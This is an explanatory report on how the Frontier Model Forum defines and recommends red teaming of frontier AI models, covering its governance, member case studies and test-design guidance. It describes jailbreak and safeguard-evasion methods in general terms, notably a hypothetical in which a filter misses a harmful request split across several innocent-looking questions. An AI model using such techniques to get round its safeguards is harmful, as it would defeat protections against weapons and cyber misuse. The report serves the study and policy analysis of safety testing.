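# The Frontier Model Forum's guidance on red teaming

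## What is the Frontier Model Forum and what does it publish?

The Frontier Model Forum (the Forum) is a non-profit industry body through which leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI) cooperate on the safety and security of their most capable models. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched it on 26 July 2023. Since October 2023 it has published guidance on how developers can look for and manage severe risks in their models. Much of this guidance relates to red teaming, in which testers attack or probe a model in an organised way to find out what harm it could do. The firms whose models are tested this way fund the Forum and help write the guidance.

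### Members, governance and money

Amazon and Meta joined the Frontier Model Forum on 20 May 2024, according to the dates on its *Publications* page. The Forum's *Membership* page lists six members: the four founders, Amazon and Meta. None of them is a Chinese developer.

The Forum probably still has six member firms at the end of 2026. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025*, which dates from November 2025 or later, lists board members from all six, and the Forum had announced no departure on its publications page by the end of July 2026. There is some reason for doubt, because in August 2026 the Forum's home page, *Advancing frontier AI safety and security*, named only the four founders. But this is weak evidence that Amazon and Meta have left, since the page was still promoting a technical report from April 2025, when the two had already been members for almost a year.

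To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale. For membership, the Forum defines "frontier" more loosely than the usual sense of the current state of the art. A general-purpose model counts if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, either on ordinary benchmarks or on tests of high-risk capabilities. The Forum intended this definition to allow companies somewhat behind the leader to qualify.

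Applicants also need a safety record. They must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks, publish guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that their internal reviews can delay or suspend a release. They must also support outside research, including third-party evaluations, and commit to taking part in the Forum's workshops and to paying for at least three years. The criteria do not require applicants to follow the Forum's guidance.

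The Forum is a 501(c)(6) organisation, the US tax category for trade associations and business leagues. Trade associations may lobby, but the Forum states on its *Our mission* page that it does not. It sent five comments to government bodies between September 2024 and March 2026, and its list of public testimony includes a hearing of a US House subcommittee on cybersecurity in June 2026.

Chris Meserole has led the Forum since October 2023, when he became its first executive director. He previously directed an AI and emerging technology initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. An operating board made up of one representative from each member firm oversees the Forum's work. Most of the representatives hold policy posts. Anthropic's is its head of global affairs, OpenAI's is its head of national security policy, and Meta's is its director of AI policy and governance.

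The founders planned for some outside influence through an Advisory Board, which would include a range of perspectives and help guide strategy. They promised to set it up within months, first on the launch page, *Our purpose*, and again in *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, from October 2023. When the Forum later described its governance, it mentioned the executive director and the operating board but no advisory board.

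Member fees pay for all this. Operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, and between 55 and 61 per cent of spending went to programmes. This revenue is enough for a small secretariat, but the technical knowledge in the documents has to come largely from elsewhere. The Forum says it draws on the "technical and operational expertise of its member firms".

The Forum gives itself three mandates. The first is to identify best practices for frontier AI safety and security and support the development of standards. The second is to advance research, which it does partly through the AI Safety Fund, a $12 million grant programme. The third is to help industry, government, academia and civil society share information. Under this mandate, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, the member firms signed an agreement in March 2025 to exchange information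 about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in frontier AI.

In 2023 the Forum's mission had a fourth item, using AI to address society's biggest challenges, which is no longer among its mandates. The Forum now concentrates on risks to public safety and security, above all chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and advanced cyber attacks. So its testing guidance is much more about whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network than about whether it gives offensive or biased answers.

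### The basic terms

Red teaming is older than modern AI. In ordinary computer security, a pharmacy chain that sells medicines online might hire specialists to attack its own website. The specialists try stolen passwords, upload forged prescriptions and phone the help desk pretending to be a doctor. They record every method that worked so the chain can block it before a thief uses it. Unlike an inspector with a checklist of security measures, a red team tries to break in and chooses its own methods, as a thief would.

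A *model* is the trained network alone, while a *system* is the product customers use, which includes the model and its filters, tools and interface. In the pharmacy analogy, the model is the pharmacist, who knows which medicines are poisonous, and the system is the pharmacist together with the counter, the till and the locked cabinet. If a system's filters block every dangerous answer the model gives, testing the model alone will overstate what a customer can get from the system. It will also show what could happen if the filters failed.

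A *safeguard* is anything that stops a model's dangerous knowledge from reaching the wrong user. Developers build some safeguards into the model by training it to refuse certain requests. Others operate outside the model. Anthropic, for instance, runs its model Claude Fable 5 alongside classifiers, which are AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses in cybersecurity.

A *jailbreak* is a way around the safeguards that works more than once. In the pharmacy example, it would be a cover story that gets the medicine from any branch on any day and that customers can share. With an AI model, it is typically a prompt worded to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give, or to get past the filters.

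Before the chain hires testers, it has to decide whom it is worried about. A teenager with a borrowed identity card and a gang with a good printer have different goals, methods and very different amounts of time and money. A *threat model* is a written description of such people, the steps they would take and their resources. Testers need one to judge how serious their findings are. A trick that takes a month and a printing press is a much more serious finding if the chain fears gangs than if it fears only teenagers.

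A *capability threshold* is the level of dangerous ability at which stricter safeguards apply. Developers must test a new model to find out whether it has crossed a threshold. If the testers do not try hard enough, the model will seem to be below a threshold it has already passed.

A *frontier AI framework* is a developer's written policy on which capabilities it checks for and which safeguards follow. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) sets out the usual components. The developer identifies the main risks, sets capability thresholds, assesses whether a model has reached them, and adds safeguards where the model could otherwise enable serious harm. It also sets rules for risk governance. This outline follows the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies made around a summit in Seoul in May 2024. According to the Forum, every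 member firm had written and published its own framework naming advanced cyber threats as a key risk by February 2026.

### How the Forum writes its documents

The Forum publishes most of its guidance as issue briefs and technical reports. An issue brief is a short paper on one question, such as where to set a threshold for biological risk. A technical report is a longer account of how developers carry out one part of a framework.

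The Forum has given the most detail about how it produced its biology briefs. It held bi-monthly working group meetings of biosafety experts from member firms and elsewhere, and their discussions fed into three briefs. One was the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025), which the Forum attributes to discussions among member firms and "the wider biosafety community". The red-teaming definition belongs to another programme, and the page on the Forum's *Frontier AI Frameworks Workstream* is vaguer about method. The Forum writes there that it draws heavily on member firms and external experts, seeks out researchers and policymakers, and publishes after "careful review". It does not name the reviewers or describe any stage at which the public can comment on a draft. Outsiders evidently contribute knowledge, but the description does not show whether they can change a conclusion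 that the member firms dislike.

Many of the briefs are tentative. Of the eighteen that the Forum had issued by the end of July 2026, eight have "preliminary", "early" or "emerging" in their titles. Some report the member firms' views so far. For example, the Forum presents its biosafety threshold as an emerging industry consensus, and its scheme for reporting biological test results as preliminary thinking across the firms.

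The Forum began publishing its technical reports in April 2025, as a follow-up to its briefs on frameworks, and had published five by February 2026. It calls *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) "a snapshot of current practices" across the field, not an account of any one organisation's methods. In *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), it outlines current approaches, expects them to change, and says its members are still developing standardised methods for assessing capabilities. Describing the field as a whole probably makes it easier for competitors to pool what they know, but readers cannot tell which firms follow a given practice.

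The table lists the publications most relevant to red teaming. The Forum released the earliest, *What is Red Teaming?*, as a "working group update" and now files it with the issue briefs. In the latest, according to Ferreira (2026), the Forum proposed a rating system for jailbreaks in the style of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to rank software flaws by severity. Ferreira's report, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, appeared on 10 November 2026.

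| Date | Publication | Kind | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | *What is Red Teaming?* | Issue brief | A shared definition, with case studies |
| 31 July 2024 | *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief | How to design and run safety tests |
| 20 December 2024 | *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief | Kinds of test before release |
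| 20 December 2024 | *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief | Kinds of biological test, by method and domain |
| 18 March 2025 | *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* | Issue brief | Which results to publish, share with trusted experts or keep private |
| 22 April 2025 | *Frontier Capability Assessments* | Technical report | How developers test for dangerous capabilities |
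| 30 June 2025 | *Frontier Mitigations* | Technical report | Safeguards |
| 4 August 2025 | *Third-Party Assessments* | Technical report | Testing and review by outsiders |
| 13 February 2026 | *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* | Technical report | Thresholds, assessments and safeguards for cyber attacks |
| 7 July 2026 | *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* | Issue brief | Testing in more than one language |
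| November 2026 | Jailbreak rating system | Proposed framework | Severity by capability gained, scope and ease of deployment |

Developers have good reason to play a large part in writing such documents, because they have the models and much of the practical experience of testing them. But when the tested firms write the guidance, readers will want to know what it binds them to, and whether following it would mean doing anything they were not already doing. Three of the member firms seem to see room for another body. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that they intend to set up a self-regulator, and adds that, according to later reports, it would set standards for testing models before release. The plan would be harder to explain if the Forum's guidance already did that.

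## What does the Forum mean by red teaming?

The Frontier Model Forum has defined red teaming several times, and the definitions differ slightly. The earliest and fullest is in *What is Red Teaming?*, a brief from 24 October 2023. The later definitions are a few sentences each, in documents on other topics. By the end of July 2026, the Forum had listed no revised version of the brief among its publications, so the later definitions have not formally replaced the first.

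### The 2023 definition

The Forum wrote the brief because it saw "a lack of clarity" about what AI red teaming was. The brief starts from the older cybersecurity practice of the same name, then defines red teaming for frontier models as "a structured process for probing AI systems and products" to identify "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats".

The Forum calls red teaming a "structured process", meaning that somebody plans the probing and uses the results. A customer who gets a bad answer by chance is not red teaming. The Forum adds that the process is iterative. The findings help a firm decide what to measure on a large scale and which safeguards to build, and the firm then tests again to see whether the safeguards worked. The Forum does not say how much structure is enough, but "structured" cannot mean that testers follow a script, because one of its examples is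 a round of testing that Microsoft describes as open-ended and exploratory.

"Systems and products" suggests everything that customers use. The Forum stresses that red teaming often covers data, infrastructure and applications as well as the model's answers. It almost certainly meant to include tests of a model on its own too, although a strict reading of the phrase leaves them out. Several of the tests it later describes used a model with few or none of the usual safeguards.

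The definition has three targets: harmful capabilities, harmful outputs and "infrastructural threats". A harmful capability is something the model can do, such as explaining how to grow a pathogen, while a harmful output is something it actually produces, such as an insult. A model may have a dangerous capability but refuse to show it, so a tester who only collects harmful outputs would miss it. The Forum does not explain "infrastructural threats", but its mention of data and infrastructure suggests weaknesses in the computers and software around the model, such as a way to steal customers' records through a chatbot. None of the case studies in the brief describes a test for such weaknesses.

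The Forum's definition for AI also doesn't require anyone to play the adversary, as red teams do in cybersecurity. Probing the system is enough, so a panel of lawyers who spent a week asking a chatbot awkward questions would qualify.

### The four case studies

Most of the brief consists of case studies, one from each of the four founding firms.

| Firm | Target | Testers | Access | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
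| Microsoft | GPT-4, then Bing Chat | Over 20 company experts, then over 50 | The raw model, then the application with its safeguards | A list of risks, and examples for larger measurements |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 41 outside experts | Early versions, some with unfinished safeguards | Risks for further research and testing |
| Google DeepMind | A chatbot based on its model Gopher | A language model | Automatic questioning | About 500,000 questions, by the brief's count |
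| Anthropic | Its own models | Biosecurity experts, for over 150 hours | An interface without the usual monitoring | A judgement about biological risk, and repeatable tests |

Microsoft learned of OpenAI's new model, GPT-4, in October 2022 and expected its teams to want it for their products. More than 20 of its experts, from fields such as law, policy, engineering and security, tested the model before Microsoft added any safeguards. They also gave a small group of national security specialists access and interviewed them about the dangers in their field. At this stage the testers wanted to find as many kinds of failure as they could.

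The second round took place during the development of Bing Chat, the first Microsoft product to use GPT-4. More than 50 company experts tested the application with its safeguards in place. In weekly sprints, they attacked the most important features and risk areas, recorded the results, and passed them to the teams responsible for measuring and reducing risk. They had a list of known risks from the first round and still found new ones. Microsoft concluded that it had to test both the bare model and the application, because many risks depend on how people use a product. It also warned that the sprints could not replace large-scale measurement. Other teams used examples from the sprints to build larger sets of test data.

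OpenAI had started on the same model two months earlier, in August 2022, when it began recruiting outside experts in fields ranging from chemistry and nuclear risk to education and healthcare. It chose the fields partly because of problems that earlier language models had shown, and partly because users were interested in applying the models there. The number 41 comes from the Forum's brief. OpenAI's own *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the same starting date as the brief, and both say the experts could use early versions of GPT-4 and versions with safeguards still in development. The report also says that OpenAI tested the launch version internally on 10 March 2023, which the brief leaves out.

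OpenAI was already using the term loosely. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists stress testing, boundary testing and red teaming as parts of the work, then refers to all of these "informally as 'red teaming'", so the term means both the whole exercise and one part of it. The report also cautions that the exercise was not a comprehensive evaluation of every possible risk, and the Forum's case study repeats the caution almost word for word.

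Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, used a language model as the attacker. The attacking model writes questions that seem likely to provoke a harmful reply, the target model answers them, and a scoring model picks out the questions that worked. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022) describes how the researchers used this method to look for offensive language. All three models were versions of Gopher. The attacker was Gopher itself, a network with 280 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). The target was the same network with a hand-written introduction that made it behave like a chatbot. The scoring model was a smaller version with 1.4 billion parameters, which the researchers trained on examples of offensive dialogue. They found that existing tools that ignored the earlier part of a conversation were poor at this task.

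According to the Frontier Model Forum, versions of this method produced about 500,000 questions that drew offensive replies. That figure may be the total number of questions the attacker wrote, since the method generates many questions and keeps the successful ones. The questions did at least as well as ones people had written in earlier research. Google DeepMind also used the method to look for leaked data, inappropriate contact details and bias against groups of people.

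Such an exercise can find only what its judge can recognise. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, a Carnegie Mellon University study, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers often train these judges on existing datasets, which cover only some kinds of offensive reply. If an attack produced a new kind, the judge would count the attack as a failure.

Anthropic focused much more narrowly on the risk that its models could help with biological attacks. Its method also has three steps. First, Anthropic and specialists decide which threats matter most, what currently stands in an attacker's way, and which tasks would show that a model removes the obstacle. Experts then probe the model at length. Finally, Anthropic uses what they learned to build safeguards and numerical tests that it can repeat on later models. Anthropic first applied the method over six months in 2023. It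 taught the biosecurity experts how to jailbreak its models and gave them a secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement that applied to the public.

The experts found that the models could sometimes produce accurate, detailed knowledge at an expert's level, though not often in most areas. Larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that future models without safeguards could speed up the misuse of biology compared with tools such as search engines. It worried that this might happen within two to three years, or by 2026 at the latest.

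The exercises differed in more than headcount. Google DeepMind counted a single offensive reply as a success. Anthropic did not regard a single alarming answer as proof of danger, because an attacker would need precise and reliable help with many successive tasks. Microsoft and OpenAI tested the same model at about the same time, Microsoft with its own staff and OpenAI with outsiders, and both looked for almost any kind of harm. A firm that copied Google DeepMind's Gopher method would learn a lot about insults but probably very little about pathogens, while one that copied Anthropic's method would learn nothing about how its finished product behaves with the monitoring switched on.

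The Forum presents these approaches to show the range of techniques that firms already use. It does not choose between them or set a minimum that all four firms would have to meet. The case studies are largely the firms' own accounts. Anthropic's is in the first person, and parts of OpenAI's repeat its earlier report. Anthropic comes closest to calling for a common method. In the Forum's brief, it describes red teaming as "presently more art than science", and it wanted a repeatable process so that people could compare models from a shared baseline.

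### How the wording changed

The Forum did not build on its definition at first. In July 2024, its *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* recommended testing models and systems under both intended use and "adversarial exploitation". The second condition sounds like red teaming, but the paper does not use the term.

The Forum next defined red teaming in December 2024, borrowing its wording from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order defines AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in ...", often in a controlled environment and with the developer's cooperation. It adds that dedicated red teams usually do this testing, using adversarial methods, and that the flaws they look for include harmful or discriminatory outputs, unforeseen behaviour and risks of misuse. Seven months before the order, OpenAI's GPT-4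 report had quoted a very similar definition from earlier work.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* quotes only the order's first sentence and changes "an AI system" to "an AI model or system" inside the quotation marks. The change fills the gap in the 2023 definition, which mentioned only systems and products. The footnote also misnumbers the order as 14410. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month after the taxonomy came out. The wording thereby lost its official standing in the United States, but the Forum had only ever used it as a description.

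The Forum's own additions matter more than the quotation. The Forum says red teaming usually differs from capability evaluations in how adversarial it is, meaning how far the testers imitate a particular threat actor. This brings back the attacker, who was missing in 2023. The taxonomy also separates red teaming from benchmarks, which are standardised and usually automatic tests whose results a firm can compare across models. Red teaming is better for discovering new risks, and benchmarks and other systematic measurements can then show how common those risks are.

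In a separate taxonomy for biology published the same day, the Frontier Model Forum calls red-team exercises "dynamic, adversarial, and interactive". "Dynamic" is the important addition. A human tester reads the model's answer and decides what to try next, so nobody can write the whole test in advance. The Forum also says that red teaming focuses more than benchmarks do on whether existing safeguards hold up under attack.

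An appendix to the biology taxonomy lists 18 public documents that describe or mention biological tests of AI. The Forum labels 12 as involving benchmarks and six as involving red teaming. The categories overlap in practice. For example, the Forum files a study by RAND, an American research organisation, under both red teaming and controlled studies, which compare people who have an AI model with people who do not.

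The two December taxonomies differ slightly on automation. The general one says that some companies already use automated red teaming, although human experts often do the work. The biology one describes it as still "under development", perhaps because biology was behind other fields. Automated red teaming had made up a quarter of the case studies in 2023, but it was now an exception to the usual practice.

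In its April 2025 report on capability assessments, the Frontier Model Forum shortened the definition to a phrase in parentheses, "structured testing efforts where experts simulate potential attacks or deliberate misuse". This is the clearest wording so far, but it would probably exclude some of the Forum's original examples. No experts simulated an attack on Gopher. Microsoft's first testers were experts, but they were looking for all kinds of failures, including ones that can happen without an attacker.

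The Forum's next two reports were mainly about safeguards. *Frontier Mitigations* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025), published in June 2025, describes external red teams as specialised firms that do adversarial testing and have expertise in a field such as biosecurity. It also describes exercises in which a red team attacks the safeguards while a blue team defends them and watches for attacks. The colours come from the US military, which by the 1960s was using a "red team" to model the Soviet Union's behaviour, according to Feffer and colleagues.

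The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (August 2025) almost completely replaces the term "red teaming" with "adversarial testing", and mentions red teaming only as something testers should have experience of. It defines adversarial testing as structured attempts to get round a model's safeguards and draw out harmful behaviour with techniques that malicious actors might use. This definition is stricter about method, since testers must try to break something, and narrower in purpose. It fits Microsoft's work on the raw GPT-4 badly, because that work aimed to see what the model would do before Microsoft had added its own safeguards.

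The Frontier Model Forum used the term again in its February 2026 report on cyber risks, which describes cybersecurity experts who actively probe a model, for instance by asking it to help write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) or deceive a victim. Unlike benchmarks, these exercises depend on the experts' "expertise and creativity". In 2023, Google DeepMind had called this dependence on creativity a weakness of manual testing, because a less inventive tester could miss something critical. Both views can be right, since an inventive expert may find a problem that no benchmark tests for, but the firm cannot count on the next expert to find it too.

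| Document | What it includes | What it drops or leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming brief, October 2023 | Harmful capabilities, outputs and infrastructural threats; human or automated testers | Any need to imitate an attacker |
| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Flaws of many kinds, discrimination among them; usually dedicated red teams | Infrastructure, at least by name |
| General taxonomy, December 2024 | Models as well as systems; imitation of a threat actor | Infrastructure; the order's mention of discrimination |
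| Biology taxonomy, December 2024 | A tester who reacts to the model; the strength of safeguards | Fixed lists of questions, which count as benchmarks |
| Capability report, April 2025 | Experts who simulate attacks or misuse | Automated testers; harm without an attacker |
| Report on outside testers, August 2025 | Attempts to get round safeguards with an attacker's techniques | The name "red teaming"; tests of models that have no safeguards |
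| Cyber report, February 2026 | Security experts and their creativity; some automated protocols | An explicit need to imitate a particular attacker; harms outside cybersecurity |

Some of the narrowing comes from the subject of each document, since there is no reason to discuss insults in a report on cyber attacks. But the general trend follows the Forum's wider turn towards weapons and hacking. The drawback is that a definition built on attacks and deliberate misuse does not clearly cover a model that treats some users worse than others when nobody is attacking it. Such bias was among the harms in Google DeepMind's exercise, and OpenAI had recruited experts in fairness.

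The older, broader sense is also still in use. In July 2026 the Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* used "adversarial elicitation" for attempts to get dangerous help from a model in other languages. It reserved "red-teaming" for an event organised by a Singaporean government agency, in which over 350 people from nine Asian countries got models to produce more than 1,000 stereotypes. That event was much closer to the Gopher exercise than to the expert attacks of the April 2025 definition.

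### Do 500 fixed prompts count?

Suppose a firm writes 500 requests for help with weapons and hacking. Every time it changes its model, a script sends the model all 500 and a second program counts the refusals. This test is useful and cheap to run, but the Forum's documents differ on whether it counts as red teaming.

Under the 2023 brief, the firm could probably call its test red teaming, because the test is structured, probes the model, and looks for harmful outputs. Nothing in the brief's definition excludes the 500 prompts. The firm could also point to Gopher, where one program asked the questions and another marked the answers. However, Gopher's attacker generated new questions to find unknown failures, while the 500 prompts only check for known ones. The brief also treats large-scale measurement as a step that follows red teaming, and the 500 prompts look more like that later step.

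The borrowed sentence in the December 2024 taxonomy would also cover the test, which is a structured effort to find flaws. But in the surrounding text, the Frontier Model Forum describes benchmarks as tests that a firm can repeat exactly and usually runs automatically, which fits the 500 prompts much better. The firm could still say that its prompts imitate what a terrorist would type. That would make them somewhat adversarial, but they would still be a fixed list that the firm can repeat exactly, like a benchmark.

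The scripted prompts count as a benchmark under the Frontier Model Forum's biology taxonomy, which gives tests of whether a model refuses harmful queries as an example of one. They also lack the interaction that red teaming requires, because the script sends the second prompt regardless of how the model responds to the first.

Under the April 2025 wording, running the script almost certainly doesn't count as red teaming, because no expert simulates anything while it runs. The firm would have a slightly better case if weapons experts had written the prompts. But the Frontier Model Forum lists benchmarks and red teaming separately in that wording, and experts often write benchmarks too.

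Under the August 2025 definition, whether a firm's fixed list of 500 prompts counts as adversarial testing depends on what the prompts contain. A plain request for a bomb recipe makes no attempt to get around a safeguard, so 500 plain requests would not count. If the firm wrapped each request in a known jailbreak, it would be using an attacker's technique, and the test would meet the wording of the definition. But it would still miss much of the purpose, because the Frontier Model Forum values adversarial testing for its ability to reveal weaknesses that testing on terms agreed in advance might miss, and a fixed list is set in advance.

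The prompts don't count as red teaming under the February 2026 report either. The Frontier Model Forum classifies tests of how a model responds to potentially harmful requests as benchmarks, and it contrasts standardised benchmarks with red teaming. The report does say that red teaming is starting to include automated protocols, so a program that changed its questions in response to the answers might qualify one day, though a fixed list of prompts would not.

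So the same test probably once counted as red teaming but no longer does, and the Forum has never announced a change. A firm that prefers the broader definition can still cite the 2023 brief, which is the only document the Forum has devoted to what red teaming means.

### Is the term too vague for policy?

Feffer and colleagues argue that red teaming, as governments and companies publicly describe it, is too vague to base rules on. They support this argument by quoting the Forum's own remark about the lack of clarity. They examined six exercises, including all four from the Forum's brief, and surveyed the research literature. They also analysed public comments sent to the US standards agency NIST and held a workshop with experts.

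They mainly criticize the Executive Order's definition. It does not specify which risks red teaming should catch, who should take part besides the developer, or what resources participants should have. It also leaves open what should happen to the findings and whether a firm needs other kinds of tests. They ask whether red teaming is "the stuff of policy" or "the stuff of vibes", meaning an idea that is useful for rallying people but not for making rules.

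The case studies lend this some support. Some organisations ran one round of tests and others ran many. Most of the exercises had a broad aim, such as finding "harmful" behaviour, in the hope that testers would explore widely, but they did not always do so. In an exercise on an early version of Anthropic's Claude, some testers with limited time kept returning to the same area because harmful answers were easy to get there. Of the Forum's four cases, only the GPT-4 and Gopher exercises led to public examples of the harmful behaviour, and even then the full set of attacks stayed private.

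This means that two firms can both truthfully say they have red teamed a model, even when one has done far more than the other. Feffer and colleagues say that offering red teaming as the answer to every worry about AI comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them. They still think red teaming may be valuable as a broad label, and that firms may well use it effectively in private. They acknowledge that they could judge only what firms had disclosed.

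As a remedy, they propose a bank of questions for every exercise. Beforehand, the organisers should state which version of the model they are testing, which safeguards are in place, what threat they have in mind and what would count as success. During the exercise, they should record who is on the team and how much time, computing power and access the testers have. Afterwards, they should say who will see the results, what the exercise cost and who must fix the problems.

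On these questions, the Forum's later definitions are better but still incomplete. They give more detail about who does the testing, usually human experts, and about the threat, usually an attack or deliberate misuse. They are strongest on how red teaming relates to other tests. The 2023 brief was unclear about where red teaming ends and large-scale measurement begins, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's taxonomy describes benchmarks, red teaming and controlled trials separately. A reader who knows the taxonomy can at least ask a firm which of the three it means.

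None of the definitions specifies how much work red teaming requires, what result a firm should treat as a failure, or who must be told about it. Anthropic's 150 hours and OpenAI's 41 experts come from particular exercises, and the Forum has not made either figure a minimum.

The definition's vagueness is a problem for any rule that relies on the definition alone. A regulator who adopted the April 2025 wording could tell a firm that 500 automatic prompts are not red teaming, but would have no grounds in that wording to object if the firm then paid two experts to attack the model for an afternoon. The vagueness may be harmless if another document supplies the procedure, just as a law can define a financial audit in one sentence and leave the procedure to an auditing standard.

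## What does the Forum recommend when a test is designed and run?

*Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*, from July 2024, is the closest thing the Forum has to a testing procedure. The Forum based it on interviews and workshops with safety experts from its member firms. It covers all kinds of safety tests, including red teaming. The Forum calls it "preliminary thinking" and warns that there is little scientific consensus on how to measure AI safety. Besides some advice on disclosure, the brief contains five recommendations on designing and running a test.

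### The five recommendations

The Forum recommends that experts in the relevant field help design a test, interpret its results and improve it later. Otherwise testers may misunderstand the danger they are looking for. Someone who knows no virology might find a page of textbook biology alarming and overlook a short, correct answer about the step where most attempts fail. The Forum is fairly firm about this, saying a test "should be grounded in domain-specific expertise". It is less firm about cases where scientists disagree about a risk, saying only that the design should "endeavor" to include a range of views and that open discussion among experts is the ideal.

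The Forum calls it "essential" to test the whole system as well as the model whenever a product has safeguards, such as filters, on top of the model. Testing both shows a developer how much the product's safety depends on those safeguards. The Forum adds that customers usually can't access the model without them, so testing the whole system best reflects the product they use. That argument fails when a developer publishes the model for anyone to download, because users can then run it without the safeguards.

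The Forum's most tentative recommendation is that in many cases evaluations "should consider" measuring marginal risk, which is the risk a system adds to what people could already do. This is meant to keep testers from attributing risk to a model when any search engine would supply the same information.

Small changes in the wording of a question can change a model's answer a lot, so a firm that asks each question once may get a reassuring result by luck. The Forum therefore says tests "should" include several kinds of prompt for each task, and that testers "may consider" generating them automatically. Its example is a model that might respond differently to a question about making an explosive device than to one about homemade fireworks. Because most people who ask about fireworks probably have no interest in making a bomb, testers also need a rule for when an answer to an innocent-sounding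 question counts as a failure. The Forum doesn't discuss one.

The Forum also considers it "essential" to test both intended use and adversarial exploitation. Tests of ordinary use miss what a determined attacker could do, and simulated attacks miss accidental harm, such as a chatbot telling a parent the wrong dose of a medicine. The Forum notes that the two kinds of test need different methods and expertise, so a firm probably can't follow this advice with its red team alone.

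### Marginal and absolute risk

Absolute risk is how much harm people could do with a system. Marginal risk is the part of that harm they could not do without the system. Suppose a firm tests a model with two harmless tasks that stand in for steps in making a weapon. For each task, 50 volunteers can use only a search engine, and another 50 can also use the model. The figures below are imaginary.

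| Task | Success with a search engine | Success with the model as well | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a published recipe | 60% | 66% | 6 points |
| Work out why a laboratory procedure failed | 2% | 22% | 20 points |

The model makes much more difference to the laboratory procedure than to the recipe, so a firm with limited time for safeguards should start with the procedure. The recipe has the higher absolute risk, because two-thirds of the people with the model find it, but most of them would have found it anyway. The 6-point difference for the recipe comes from three people out of 50, so it may not be real. The 20-point difference for the procedure comes from ten people and is much less likely to be luck.

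The result also depends on what the volunteers without the model can use. If they had an older, free chatbot, perhaps 15 per cent of them would fix the procedure, and the difference would fall from 20 points to 7. The new model would look safer even though it was just as capable. The Forum uses web search as the baseline in its own example, but it does not prescribe a baseline. Where scientists disagree about a risk, it would ideally like experts to discuss the choice openly.

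A moving baseline can also hide a trend. If a firm compares each new model with the previous one, and each adds five points, no single release looks alarming, even though the total increase after four releases is 20 points.

The Forum thinks absolute risk may be the better measure in some cases. With harmful bias, for example, whether a system is biased at all can matter more than whether it is more biased than the alternatives.

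### Testing before and after safeguards

The Frontier Model Forum's December 2024 taxonomy divides safety tests by purpose. In the table, fine-tuning means extra training that adjusts a finished model, prompt engineering means wording requests carefully, and scaffolding means software that lets a model use tools or work through a task in steps.

| | Maximal capability evaluation | Safeguard evaluation | Uplift study |
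|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find the most harm the model could do, and so which safeguards it needs | Find what harm is still possible with safeguards on, to guide decisions about release | Measure how much the model helps people compared with other resources |
| Timing | After the model has learned to follow instructions, before safeguards | After fine-tuning and safeguards | Not stated |
| Tools | Fine-tuning, prompt engineering and scaffolding, often with people involved | Mainly prompt engineering, more often automated | A controlled trial |
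| When to repeat | Not stated | After changes to the training data, safeguards, fine-tuning or tools, or when the model becomes part of a larger system | Not stated |

The experiment with the volunteers was an uplift study, and its result is the difference in the last column. For maximal capability evaluations, the Forum wants testers to assume a specific attacker, such as someone who has stolen the model but has little computing power or data for retraining it. Almost any model would probably look dangerous if testers assumed an attacker with unlimited resources.

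Imagine a developer with a new model called Heron. The threat model describes an amateur with a paid account who wants to grow a dangerous virus. The developer runs the maximal capability evaluation after training Heron to follow instructions but before training it to refuse any. Heron scores well on virology benchmarks. Then a red team of virologists plays the amateur, asks follow-up questions and finds that Heron is very good at explaining why an experiment failed, a skill no benchmark had covered. The developer runs an uplift study on this skill with harmless materials, and volunteers with Heron do much better than those without it.

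The developer now trains Heron to refuse such questions and adds a filter. In the safeguard evaluation, a script sends thousands of harmful requests and Heron blocks nearly all of them. A red team attacks the same version and finds that the filter misses a harmful request split across several innocent-looking questions. The developer builds a large automated test to measure how often this trick works, then improves the filter.

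The Forum advises running the safeguard evaluation again because the safeguards have changed. The same applies when the developer later gives Heron a web browser, and when another company builds Heron into its laboratory software. The Forum does not say which company should do the testing in that last case.

Red teaming appears twice in Heron's story because the Forum classes it as a method, which can serve more than one purpose. The tests before and after safeguards are added also need attackers with different knowledge. The virologists had to know which answers would help someone grow a virus, while the people attacking the filter mostly had to know how to get around it.

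Adding a web browser to Heron may weaken its safeguards and make it more capable, but the taxonomy calls only for a new safeguard evaluation. The Frontier Model Forum partly addressed this gap in April 2025, when it suggested that developers could treat capability results as valid for a limited time, because outsiders may find better ways of using a model in the months after its release.

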